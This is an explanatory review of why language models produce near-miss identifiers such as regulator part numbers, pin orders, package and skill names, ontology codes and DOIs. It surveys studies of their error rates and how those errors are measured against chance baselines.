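# Why language models produce near-miss identifiers, and what research on human partial recall predicts

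## What identifiers are and how recall errors in them are measured

An identifier is a string that picks out one item by convention, such as a part number, the label of a pin on a chip, the name of a software package, a code in a medical vocabulary, or the DOI of a journal article. Large language models will usually produce an identifier on request, but often the result has the right form and a few wrong characters. Such a string is a near miss, which shares most of its characters, or its family and format, with the target, the correct identifier the user wanted. Most of the technical literature classes near misses as "hallucinations". Clinical psychology has a narrower term, "confabulation", for a false item that comes from memory and passes for fact with no intent to deceive.

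### One digit apart

The LM317 and the LM337 are both real voltage regulators, small chips that turn an uneven supply voltage into a steady one. Their names differ by one digit. The LM317 regulates positive voltages from 1.25 V to 37 V, according to Texas Instruments' *LM317 3-Pin Adjustable Regulator* (1997, revised April 2025). The LM337 regulates negative voltages from −1.2 V to −37 V, also according to Texas Instruments.

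Both chips come in the TO-220 package, a common housing with three pins in a row and a metal tab that bolts to a heat sink. Pin 1 is the adjustment pin on both. On the LM317, pin 2 is the output and pin 3 is the input, and the LM337 reverses these two. Fairchild Semiconductor (2011) gave its own LM337 the same order, so the order is not specific to one manufacturer.

Suppose someone asks a model for an adjustable regulator for a +12 V supply and it answers "LM337". Four of the five characters match the correct "LM317", but the part is useless for the job. If the model instead answers "LM317" but gives the LM337's pin order, the supply feeds the output pin and the load connects to the input pin, so the output voltage is higher than the input voltage. Texas Instruments allows a difference of at most 0.3 V in that direction and warns that stresses beyond its absolute limits may cause permanent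 damage. Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026) write in *HWE-Bench*, a test in which language models design circuit boards, that one misconnected power pin could destroy a whole assembly.

### What a string's meaning can and cannot supply

A writer can usually replace an ordinary word such as "couch" with a synonym such as "sofa" without changing the meaning, and the rest of a sentence narrows down which words could fill a gap in it. Many identifiers have neither property. For example, the code for tremor in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs of disease, is HP:0001337. A writer can't work out those digits from what tremor is, or use a different code in their place.

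Genes allow a comparison between meaningful and arbitrary identifiers because each gene has both a symbol and a number. Tumour protein p53, for example, has the symbol TP53 and the number HGNC:11998. In *From memorization to generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) gave a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) extra training on 600 term-code pairs from each of several vocabularies, then tested it on 600 held-back pairs. The model improved on unseen pairs mainly where the code was a gene symbol. For arbitrary codes, the training helped with the pairs it covered but did little for the rest, and for gene numbers it barely helped even with the pairs it covered. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) makes the same distinction. A model can work out what a rare term means from its context, but getting the code right depends on the code having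 appeared in its training data.

Both studies concern biomedical codes, so applying the result to electronics is an inference, though it seems reasonable given how part numbers are built. LM317KCSE3, for example, is a part number used to order from Texas Instruments.

| Piece | Example | What it encodes | Inferable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | LM | The maker's series, loosely | Partly |
| Family | 317 | The circuit and its temperature grade | The grade, yes; the circuit, no |
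| Variant | None here; HV, M or L on sister parts | Voltage or current rating | Partly |
| Package suffix | KCS | TO-220 housing | Only with the maker's own key |
| Tail | E3 | Nothing that the published naming scheme explains | No |

Part-number prefixes originally identified the manufacturer, but have since spread to other manufacturers. The datasheet *KA317 / LM317* covers one regulator under two prefixes, and Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Motorola have all sold an LM337.

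Part of the family number follows a rule, and part is arbitrary. The first digit depends on the temperature range. Texas Instruments' *LM137, LM337-N 3-Terminal Adjustable Negative Regulators* (1999) specifies that the LM137 works from −55 °C. The LM237 works from −25 °C and the LM337 from 0 °C, according to Texas Instruments' *LM237, LM337* (1999). Someone who knows the LM317 and this rule could therefore arrive at the LM117, which is a real part. No such rule connects "negative" to the 3 in the middle, so that digit has to be remembered.

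Variant letters are easier to guess. The LM317 supplies 1.5 A, the LM317M 0.5 A and the LM317L 0.1 A, so M and L presumably stand for medium and low. The LM317HV takes 60 V, while the plain LM317 takes 40 V. But a guesser still has to know which combinations manufacturers make.

Each maker has its own rules for package suffixes. Texas Instruments writes KCS for the TO-220 and DCY for a smaller surface-mount package, and adds R for parts on a reel. In Motorola's *Three-Terminal Adjustable Negative Voltage Regulator*, a T marks the plastic package with three legs and a B before it marks a wider temperature range, hence LM337BT. But even one maker's rules don't fully determine which part numbers exist. Texas Instruments lists fifteen orderable LM317 numbers. One of the three TO-220 numbers ends in E3, and some of the surface-mount numbers end in G3. Combining these pieces by analogy gives LM317KCSG3,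 which looks normal but is not on the list.

### Tokens, recall and copying

A language model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that range from a single character to a whole word. A long part number usually takes several, and where the cuts fall depends on the model. To write one, the model takes in the prompt together with everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then selects a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The cycle then starts again with the longer text. For a question $q$ and an identifier made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the probability of the whole string is a product:

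$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid q, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an identifier has six tokens and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right when the earlier ones are right. It then produces the full string correctly about 53% of the time ($0.9^6$). Long arbitrary strings are harder than short ones because each extra token is another chance for error. If a token boundary falls after "LM3", both "17" and "37" complete a real part number, and only the wording of the question and what the model learned in training can favour one over the other. Token-by-token generation doesn't include checking the finished string against a catalogue. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can revise a draft, but they generate the revision token by token too.

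The description so far covers recall, in which the link between an item and its identifier exists only in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can also copy an identifier that is already in the prompt, because the user pasted in a datasheet or a search tool fetched one. The model then has to find the string and reproduce it. *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for drawing circuit diagrams that relies on copying by design. One tool returns exact part names and pin lists from the library of KiCad, a circuit-design program, and another summarises the datasheet.

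Models also make errors when they work from supplied text instead of memory. In a test described in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, models chose a diagnosis code from a list of search results. In 49% of the false positives, a relevant code was on the list and the model picked a different one. Bob Martin, an engineer at the chipmaker Microchip, writes in Fierce Sensors' *AI hallucinations in embedded are, yes, a thing* that models misjudge column widths and wrapped lines when they read tables in PDF datasheets. Qiu and colleagues gave the models datasheets in a structured form, yet the best model's overall pass rate was only 8.15%. That score covers whole circuits, including their simulated behaviour, so it is weak evidence about identifiers alone. These are errors of reading, choosing and design. They need different remedies from errors of memory, and comparing them with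 human partial recall does little to explain them.

Much of the direct evidence on part numbers and pin labels comes from working engineers' reports, which often leave the distinction unclear. In *AI parsing data sheets*, a 2024 forum thread, AndyC_772 complained that ChatGPT gave pins names they do not have. It is unclear from the post whether the model had access to the datasheets. Another engineer in the thread had asked for pin-compatible voltage regulators and received invented part numbers, which does look like a recall error.

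### Three ways to be wrong

- The string may not exist. LM317KCSG3 is an example, at least as far as the current Texas Instruments list goes.
- The string may be the real identifier of some other item. Texas Instruments sells an LM337KCSE3 in the same package as the LM317KCSE3, in the same tube of 50 and with the same temperature range.
- The item may be right and an attribute of it wrong, such as a pin number. In Texas Instruments' *LM317A* (2015), the adjustment pin is pin 1 in the TO-220 package and pin 2 in the metal can, so an answer can be correct for one version of the chip and wrong for another.

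A simple lookup catches only identifiers that do not exist. Martin describes generated code with non-existent names for parts of a chip's control registers, which the model had extrapolated from the naming pattern in real files. Code editors flagged these names before anyone tried to build the program. King and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to reject unknown parts and invalid pin names, and it responds to an invalid pin name with a list of valid ones. Two swapped connections can satisfy all of those rules. To catch such errors, the system relies on a second AI agent that reviews the circuit against the user's requirements, but King and colleagues state that this review does not amount to verification.

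The mix of error types will vary with the task. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, a study of medical codes, sorts 364 errors by type. Most were omissions or codes from a different coding system. Of the rest, 5 were malformed or non-existent codes and 18 were well-formed codes for something unrelated. In this small sample, the errors that a lookup would catch were the less common of these last two kinds.

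### Measuring how far off a string is

The usual measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. LM317 becomes LM337 with one substitution, so the distance is 1. Swapping two neighbouring characters, as in LM371, gives a distance of 2.

| Target | Answer | Edit distance | Effect of the error |
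|---|---|---|---|
| LM317 | LM337 | 1 | Opposite polarity |
| LM317DCY | LM317DCYR | 1 | Same chip, on a reel of 2,500 instead of in a tube of 80 |
| LM317KCSE3 | LM317KCS | 2 | Same chip, same tube of 50 |
| HP:0001337 | HP:0001250 | 3 | Seizure instead of tremor |

Edit distance clearly does not track how harmful an error is. It also depends on how much fixed text surrounds the part that matters. The codes for tremor and seizure agree in seven of ten characters, mostly because they share a prefix and a run of zeros. Dividing by length does not fix this, because the same slip from 317 to 337 changes a fifth of the short part number but a tenth of the full order number.

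There is a bigger trap in the choice of what to measure the distance to. When a researcher asks for the code for tremor, the target is known, and the distance from answer to target is well defined. When a model writes a program and imports a package that does not exist, nobody can say for certain which package it should have been, or whether there was one. Researchers then fall back on the nearest real identifier. If $s$ is the answer, $t$ the target and $R$ the set of all real identifiers, then

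$$\min_{r \in R} d(s, r) \le d(s, t)$$

because the target is itself a member of $R$. Distance to the nearest real identifier can therefore only flatter the model. At the extreme, LM337 in place of LM317 scores a perfect 0, since LM337 is real.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, measured invented package names in the programming language Rust this way and found most of them close to a real one. Some pairs look like true near misses, such as "downcast-ref" and the real "downcast-rs". Others are doubtful. The paper matches "myenum" to the real package "tyenum", one edit away, but "my enum" is a typical placeholder in programming examples, so the invented name may be unrelated to tyenum.

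A short edit distance between an invented name and a real one is less informative when the registry holds more names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, studied 104 package names that five models had all invented. Python's registry holds about 857,000 names and JavaScript's about 4.2 million, and 81 of the 104 invented names were within two edits of a real one. Churilov concluded that a distance of 2 carries little information and tightened the criterion to 1, which 54 names met.

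Whether a package name exists depends on the registry and the date. An earlier version of the same study compared names with package lists from 2025 and reported 127 shared invented names. The count later fell to 104, partly because some names came from correct import statements, where a package's name inside a program differs from its name in the registry. An invented name can also become real later. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the whole study as real packages.

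If a model writes LM337 instead of LM317, a format check, a catalogue search and any measure based on the nearest real part will all miss the error, because LM337 is also a real part. Only someone who knows the intended part, or looks it up, will notice. Do errors like this resemble the ones people make when they half-remember a name or number? If so, decades of memory research may predict where the wrong characters fall. Is there also a signal inside the model, before or while it writes the string, that could flag a doubtful identifier in time to withhold it or look it up? People have a similar signal called the feeling of knowing, the sense that a name is in memory even though they can't recall it.

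## How often models get identifiers wrong and how close the wrong ones are

Published error rates for identifiers range from about 6% to 94%. Much of that variation comes from the kind of identifier, whether the model could look it up, and what the researchers counted as an error. Far fewer studies measure how close the wrong identifiers are to real ones, and those studies mostly cover the names of software packages and add-ons for AI agents.

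### Package names

The clearest example of wrong identifiers that are close to real ones comes from Rust, whose packages are called "crates". Zheng and colleagues gave 2,794 programming tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked every crate name in the resulting code against a list of real ones. Of 48,494 names, 10,779 (22.23%) were not on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%.

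They also ran smaller versions of the three open models, for a total of 14 models according to the paper's text and 13 according to its table. Model size had no clear effect on the error rate. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters got 20.41% of names wrong, and one with 32 billion got 20.07%. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, had no clear effect either.

Part of the explanation may be that in many of these errors the name is right but its place in the hierarchy is wrong. In 45.47% of cases, the "crate" was a real part of Rust's standard library that the code treated as a separate package. The most frequent error was "thread", which appeared 1,086 times and should have been "std::thread".

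Zheng and colleagues excluded these cases when they measured distance. The remaining 5,647 distinct names occurred 13,332 times, which is more than the 10,779 above, so the count presumably includes the additional runs. On average, they were 3.42 edits from the nearest real crate, and 86.48% of occurrences were within five edits. In 32.96% of cases, the wrong name lacked a hyphen that the nearest crate has, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response". Among the occurrences within three edits, 59.6% shared a beginning with the nearest crate and 69.5% had a similar ending.

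Some of this closeness is probably an artefact of how the names were extracted. The paper's examples of missing hyphens are httpresponse, tokentree, servicebuilder and genericarray, which are all lowercase versions of data type names in common Rust libraries. GenericArray, for example, is the main type in the crate generic-array, so correct code that uses it could be counted as a wrong crate name, one hyphen away from the real one. Five of the ten most frequent wrong names seem to come from a different extraction error. "Trefcell", "tu32", "ttcplistener", "thashset" and "tpoll" are all standard Rust names with a stray t in front, perhaps left over from a tab character, which programs often write as "\t". Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly parsed names may cause false positives, but they don't estimate how many.

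Five edits is also a loose limit for short names. Any two six-letter names that share a letter at the same position are at most five edits apart, even if they are unrelated.

An earlier study of Python and JavaScript, *We Have a Package for You!* (first posted in 2024), found invented package names that were much further from real ones. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and collected 205,474 distinct invented names. According to Zheng and colleagues, nearly half of these were six or more edits from a real name. They attribute the contrast to Rust's more standardised naming, but the difference in method could also explain it. Spracklen and colleagues took names from install commands and from lists of packages that the models gave on request, which are unlikely to include a stray data type.

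Error rates are much higher when the question contains a false name. The benchmark in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) includes prompts about packages that do not exist. Models fabricated answers to 94% of these prompts for JavaScript packages and 87% for Rust crates. The model is accepting a name that someone else made up, so these errors are weak evidence of how it remembers real ones.

### Agent skills

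A "skill" is a small bundle of instructions that an AI agent can download by name from a public registry. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for skills to four models and eight agents, and checked every returned name against the registries and GitHub. The share of distinct names that did not exist ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%. GPT-5.4-mini, which gave no name for 52.5% of the requests, had the lowest share.

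The skill format dates from December 2025, after the training data of most of these models ends. The models could search the web, but they had little or no memory of skill names. The study therefore shows what models produce when they have almost nothing to recall. They often described the job in the right format, as in "file-system-operations". In other cases they used a name from elsewhere, such as "visual-studio-code". Of the 5,669 distinct invented names, 851 are the names of real Python or JavaScript packages.

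Yuan and colleagues wrote 10,000 of the requests from descriptions of real skills, so the correct answer to each was known. Some of the wrong answers are close in meaning but far in spelling. For "retellai-common-errors", one model gave "retellai-troubleshooting", which is at least 12 edits away. Another gave "ideogram-monitoring-observability" for "ideogram-observability", adding one word, or 11 edits. Ordinary spelling errors, such as "evernote-debug-bund" for "evernote-debug-bundle", are less common.

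| Edits to the nearest real name | Rust crates (by occurrence) | Agent skills (by distinct name) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 40.8% | 9.3% |
| 3–5 | 45.7% | 34.6% |
| 6 or more | 13.5% | 56.1% |
| Mean | 3.42 | 6.85 |

The table is weak evidence that models half-remember Rust crates but merely invent skills, though they may well half-remember crates. Skill names are longer, so the same number of edits changes a smaller share of the name. Six edits leave most of "file-system-operations" intact, while three replace half of a name like "myenum". The lists of real names also differ. Yuan and colleagues measured distance against 22,805 real skills, although one registry alone lists more than 1.7 million. Adding names to the list can only shorten the distance to the nearest one or leave it unchanged, so 6.85 is an upper limit on the mean.

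A model can also give the same invented name repeatedly. When Yuan and colleagues repeated a request ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most frequent invented name 7.8 times on average. So a model that gives the same identifier every time may still be making it up.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether models could catch these errors themselves. They showed seven models a mix of real and invented skill names and asked whether each one existed. When models judged names from their own earlier answers, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of real names accepted and the share of invented names rejected) was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. They rejected about 91% of the invented names, but also 90% of the real ones.

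Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that a model cannot audit an error it is built to make seems too strong. Their models had mostly never seen the real skills either, so answering "no" to nearly everything was about the best they could do from memory. Spracklen and colleagues ran a similar check with package names, many of which do appear in training data, and three of the four models they tested scored above 75%. Together, the results suggest that self-checking depends on whether the model has anything to check against.

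### Ontology and billing codes

There are good data on how often models get codes in medical vocabularies right, but almost none on how close the wrong codes are. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had to supply the code for each of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama got 9.3%. On 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell, they got 17.8% and 16.7% right.

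The prompt told the model to return only the code, in a fixed format, so it didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. The model would presumably have declined to give some of the wrong codes if it had had the option. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. Accuracy was 0.3% for phenotype terms that nobody had used to annotate a disease and far higher for terms in common use, and this pattern is likely to last longer than the percentages themselves.

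Models of the same period did somewhat better on billing codes, which hospitals use to report diagnoses and procedures. Soroush and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave models the official description of a code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, returning the exact code for 45.9% of the older diagnosis codes (ICD-9-CM), 33.9% of the newer ones (ICD-10-CM) and 49.8% of procedure codes. A more recent test had models choose from a list of candidate codes, so it can't update these figures for recall.

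The ontology study scores each answer as right or wrong, so a code with one wrong digit counts the same as one with all seven wrong. GPT-4o missed 91% of the phenotype terms, and the scores don't show whether its wrong answers were mostly near misses or mostly random.

### References

A reference to a journal article combines an identifier, the DOI, with descriptive fields such as the title and authors, so we can see which parts of the same item models get wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the full reference to each of 931 papers, with web search on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field.

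| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Author | 91.1% |
| Year | 88.3% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% |
| Volume | 83.3% |
| Title | 80.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% |
| DOI | 75.5% |
| Issue number | 72.0% |

Meaningful fields are mostly more accurate than arbitrary numbers, as the contrast between gene symbols and gene numbers would suggest. But the comparison somewhat favors the meaningful fields, because the prompt already contained the title and the first author, and the author field counted as correct if the first author's surname matched. When all the surnames had to match, accuracy on that field fell to about 80%. Most of the titles marked wrong differed only slightly from the correct ones.

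Many of the failures in the numeric fields were also omissions. The models left out the issue number in 24.9% of cases and the DOI in 16.0%, which leaves roughly 8% of DOIs present but wrong. A missing DOI is much less harmful than a wrong one, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them.

Familiarity had a large effect on accuracy even with search available. DOI accuracy was 90.0% for highly cited papers and 52.2% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Page-number accuracy was 93.2% for the first group and 41.4% for the second.

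Some references had one wrong field, often a number. In others, the author, title and journal were all wrong because the model had described a different paper. When the author was wrong, the journal and the DOI usually were too. Some near misses substituted one whole name for another, such as "Physical Review A" for "Physical Review Letters". The names differ by many characters, but the two journals have the same publisher and overlapping subjects.

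Without search, the results are much worse. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models write short academic passages with references from memory, which produced 17,443 references. They counted a reference as existing if it closely matched a record in one of two scholarly databases. Claude Sonnet had the highest rate of existing references under any instructions, at 47.5%. When the instructions restricted references to recent years, its rate fell from 38.1% to 11.9% and GPT-4o's fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. The models still kept to the format, and nearly all of the references carried a date within the requested range.

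Their scoring also put between 36% and 61% of the references in a middle category, "unresolved", for those that partly matched a real record. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and could confirm few as near misses, meaning real papers with a detail wrong. Only 4 were real papers, 16 were fabrications that happened to overlap with some unrelated record, and 15 remained unclear.

Some fabricated references contain real parts. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers on language models and found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. Nine were what İlter calls "chimeric", meaning that they mixed details from real publications with invented details. One cites a system called ContrastiveMix as a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix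 is a short paper from the same conference, by Do, Lee and Hwang, on searching across languages. In several cases the DOI is false but begins with the correct publisher's prefix. In two others the preprint identifier is correct but the authors are wrong, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm the reference.

A language model is only the likely source of these references, because they come from published papers and nobody recorded how the authors produced them. The 0.14% is also a rate for finished papers, after any checking the authors did, so it is not an error rate for models.

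İlter's first version of the study, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of references led nowhere. Most of those were extraction errors. The software had read DOIs from PDF files and picked up the text that followed them, which made correct DOIs look invented. Of 731 supposed phantoms that İlter traced back to the source files, 652 led to the cited work and none was a fabrication. As with the stray t in the Rust names, parsing errors had produced strings that looked exactly like near misses.

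People don't reliably notice such errors either. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) examined answers to questions about scholarly papers and found wrong DOIs, journal names and authors in otherwise valid references. In a follow-up test, one expert reported errors in citation details unprompted, while eight reported them when given a list of error types.

### Part numbers, pins and registers

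I found no study that measures how far a model's wrong part numbers, pin labels or register names are from the right ones. Several benchmarks cover circuit design and programming small devices, but most of them give the model the identifiers and test how it uses them.

The board-design benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, for example, supplies the datasheets, including pin definitions. On average, the models passed 71.84% of the fixed rules about which pins should connect, before the simulation and whole-circuit tests lowered their scores. Qiu and colleagues noticed that the models nearly always connected pins with conventional names correctly, such as SDA for a data line or RST for reset, but often made mistakes with pins that can serve several functions. That resembles the difference between meaningful and arbitrary identifiers, but here the labels were in the prompt, so the difficulty was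 in using them.

With lookup tools and the best model, King and colleagues' circuit-drawing system solved 90% of its 20 tasks on the first attempt. Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, where the figure was 8.15%, used different tasks, and both systems gave the model its component data, so the gap between the two results doesn't show how much looking parts up helps.

*SchGen* (2026) comes closest to counting identifier errors separately. Experts scored generated circuit diagrams for wrong component symbols and for wrong connections. Across three settings, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.08 and 0.30 for symbol errors and between 0.82 and 6.20 for connection errors (lower is better), so most of the errors in these diagrams were in the wiring. The symbol score does not distinguish between misremembered parts and badly chosen ones.

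*PCEVAL* (Song, Lee and Jeon, 2026) tested 13 models on 50 projects for Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. The best model, o3-mini, produced a working list of connections in 66.0% of trials but a buildable layout on a breadboard (a plastic board with rows of holes for wires) in only 45.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 65.6% to 13.6%. Typical faults included putting two wires in one hole, which is a problem of spatial planning, not of remembering pin labels.

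Recall plays a larger part in a benchmark from *EmbedAgent* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They asked four reasoning models to convert programs from Arduino to ESP32, another small board with a different programming framework. Of 504 programs, 211 had syntax errors. Common causes were missing or wrong header files, which a program must call up by name, and functions that do not work with the framework version named in the prompt. These functions may be real identifiers recalled for the wrong version, but Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the 211 programs had each kind of error.

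They also print one answer that contains two actual near misses. The task involved a display that forms each digit from seven bars, and the program needed a table of ten codes specifying which bars to switch on. The model QwQ wrote 0x90 for both 0 and 9, but the code for 0 should have been 0xC0. It wrote 0xA2 for 2, but the correct code is 0xA4 if the wiring is the one the other entries assume. The other eight codes are right, and each wrong one is off by a single character. These may not be memory errors, because a programmer can work the codes out from the wiring, and a reasoning model may have tried to do so.

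DeepSeek-V3 included the table in 42 of its 45 programs for this display but adapted it correctly to the type of display in only 7. In the other 35, the model recalled the table successfully but made a design error in using it.

Two other papers describe checks on related model output, but these checks don't measure how often identifiers are wrong or how close the wrong ones are. *Symbol and Footprint Database for Electronic Components by Agentic Recognition and Generation* (2026) describes a tool in which GPT-4 draws component symbols. For basic parts, 96% of the symbols had the right number of pins, and for the densest parts none did. The automatic scores cover the number and type of pins but not their labels. *FlexEmu* (2025) describes a system that asks a model to list a microcontroller's registers, the named memory locations that control its functions, and then checks whether any two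 overlap. This check catches contradictions within the list but misses a wrong name at a free address.

### How close a random guess would be

Suppose most of a model's wrong codes for the Human Phenotype Ontology were a single digit away from a real code. Whether that showed the model half-remembers the real codes would depend on how often a guess would also be one digit away.

The codes have seven digits, so there are ten million possible strings, and 18,988 of them are real. Changing one digit of a code gives $7 \times 9 = 63$ other strings. (Insertions and deletions don't matter here, because they change the length.) All the real codes together therefore have at most

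$$18{,}988 \times 63 = 1{,}196{,}244$$

strings at a distance of one, which is about 12% of the ten million. The true share is lower because some strings are next to more than one real code. Against this baseline, "most wrong codes are one digit from a real one" would be an impressive result.

But the baseline assumes that a guesser picks from all ten million strings, and the real codes are not spread evenly over them. Imagine that they all began with 00. The guesser would then have 100,000 strings to pick from, and almost one in five would be real. Each string has 45 others in that range at a distance of one. If the real codes lay at random within the range, the chance that none of the 45 is real would be

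$$(1 - 0.19)^{45} \approx 0.00008$$

so practically every guess would be one digit away from a real code.

The actual list is between these two cases. According to *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, 34.0% of the codes begin with 000, which is about 6,456 of the 10,000 possible codes with that prefix. Someone who knows only that phenotype codes often start with three zeros, and makes up the other four digits, will produce a real code about 65% of the time.

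The crowding also lowers the baseline for someone who guesses all seven digits. The count of 1,196,244 includes 232,416 strings made by changing one of the last four digits of these 6,456 codes, but that range holds only 10,000 different strings. Counting each of those 10,000 strings once lowers the 12% to at most about 9.7%.

| What the guesser knows | Guess is a real code | A real code is one digit away | Guess is one digit from the target |
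|---|---|---|---|
| Seven digits | 0.19% | At most about 9.7% | 0.0006% |
| Seven digits, starting with 000 | About 65% | Nearly 100% | 0.36% |

The last column gives the chance that a guess is one digit away from the code the question asked for. The figure in the second row assumes that this code also starts with 000. The chance is low even for the better-informed guesser, so distance to the target is a far better test than distance to the nearest real code. If 5% of a model's wrong answers were one digit from the target, that would be about 14 times the chance rate and good evidence that the model had retained part of the code, even though the other 95% were further off.

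The share of matching characters, by contrast, means little without a baseline. The second guesser gets the "HP:", the three zeros and an average of 0.4 digits out of the remaining four right, or about 6.4 of the ten characters. Since a near miss only has to share most of its characters with the target, a guess made with no knowledge of the term would usually qualify.

Models have biases that no simple formula captures, such as a tendency to produce codes that are common in their training data. Researchers could allow for these biases by pairing each wrong code with the target of a different question and measuring those distances too. If the wrong codes are closer to their own targets than to the shuffled ones, they carry some information about their targets. This test needs only the data that the ontology studies have already collected.

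Package names need a different control because often no target is known. One could take real JavaScript package names that are not also names of Rust crates and measure the distance from each to the nearest crate name. If these also averaged three or four edits, the figure of 3.42 would mostly reflect how crowded the list of crates is. Zheng and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The baseline is probably high for part numbers as well, because a prefix such as LM followed by a three-digit number allows few possibilities, and manufacturers have used many of them.

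Even an edit distance well below the baseline doesn't show how the error arose. The code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251, and the code for seizure is HP:0001250. If a model gives the seizure code when asked for ataxia, the edit distance is 1 whether it recalled the first six digits of the right code and guessed the seventh or recalled the whole code for seizure.

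## How a model turns partial knowledge into a complete identifier

A model that gives the seizure code for ataxia is using what it stored in its weights during training. Training adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token across a huge amount of text. The model most reliably stores what recurs in that text, and some parts of an identifier recur much more often than others.

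### What training stores

All codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology share one format, so a model can learn that format from any text that mentions one of them. Learning the last four digits of the tremor code helps the model predict only that code. Similarly, many chips have part numbers with "LM" followed by three digits, but the model has to learn the 1 in LM317 from text about that chip.

Outsiders can't count how often a code appears in a commercial model's training data, so Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, used PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical papers, as a stand-in. They asked GPT-4 for the codes of 18,800 phenotype terms and counted how often each term and each code appeared in the archive. The terms averaged about 22,000 hits and the codes averaged one. Papers evidently mention terms such as "tremor" often but rarely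 include their codes, in this case "HP:0001337".

Whether GPT-4 got the code right was almost uncorrelated with the term's popularity (0.03) and more strongly correlated with the code's count (0.33). Do and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicted success from the code's count. GPT-4 got the code right for 57% of the 462 terms where the curve predicted at least even odds, and for 7% of the other 18,338.

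*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* compares nine predictors of whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B link a term to the correct identifier. The best predictor was again exposure to the code, measured by how often the code appears in PubMed Central and how often curators had used the term to annotate a disease. The length of the term and its depth in the hierarchy added little. For phenotype codes, all nine predictors together ranked a term the model got right above one it got wrong 94% to 95% of the time.

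Curators had never used 40.4% of the terms in the phenotype ontology, and the models scored 0.3% on those terms. Since overall accuracy was about 9%, accuracy on terms with at least one annotation must have averaged about 15%. The same calculation for the Gene Ontology gives 36% to 39% for annotated terms, compared with 0.4% for the rest.

A term without annotations may well have appeared in the training data, because the ontology is free to download and lists every term with its code. If so, a few exposures were not enough for the models to learn the code.

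The study also found that models did better on phenotype codes that begin with 000, even after controlling for the other predictors. It suggests that the tokenizer splits these codes in a consistent way, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gene Ontology codes also have seven digits, 15.9% of them begin with 000, and the zeros made almost no difference there. Lucky guessing doesn't explain it either, since a model that knows the three zeros still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the other four digits. The age of the terms might. If curators assign numbers roughly in order, the low numbers belong to the oldest terms, which have had the most time to appear in print. Annotation counts and PubMed Central counts are rough measures of exposure, so the leading zeros may reflect some exposure that those counts miss.

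Gene symbols are the main exception to the exposure pattern. GPT-4 gave the right symbol for 95% of protein names, and a symbol's hit count did not predict whether the model got it right. Do and colleagues point out that symbols such as NEFL, for neurofilament light chain, resemble the names they stand for and that biologists use them like words. But the symbols also average 11,366 hits each, and even the rarest groups had more than 100, far more than almost any phenotype code. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of meaning from that of frequency.

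Extra training gives a more direct test because the experimenter controls the exposure. Pericharla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 pairs per vocabulary in one version of their study. They presented each pair in five wordings and repeated the whole set 20 times, for a total of 100 exposures per pair.

| Asked for | Trained pairs that became right | Untrained pairs that became right | Untrained pairs that became wrong |
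|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gene Ontology code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |

The low figure for trained gene symbols is mostly a ceiling effect, since the model already got about 70% of them right. The contrast between the two kinds of arbitrary code is harder to explain. Pericharla and colleagues think that extra training mainly strengthens existing weak links, and that most phenotype codes are too rare to have left any. They also cite work in which a model learned such codes after up to 100 passes, so their result reflects their gentle training method as well as the codes.

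For untrained pairs, even gene symbols show a net gain of only 2.4 percentage points. Training on some Gene Ontology codes made the model slightly worse at the others.

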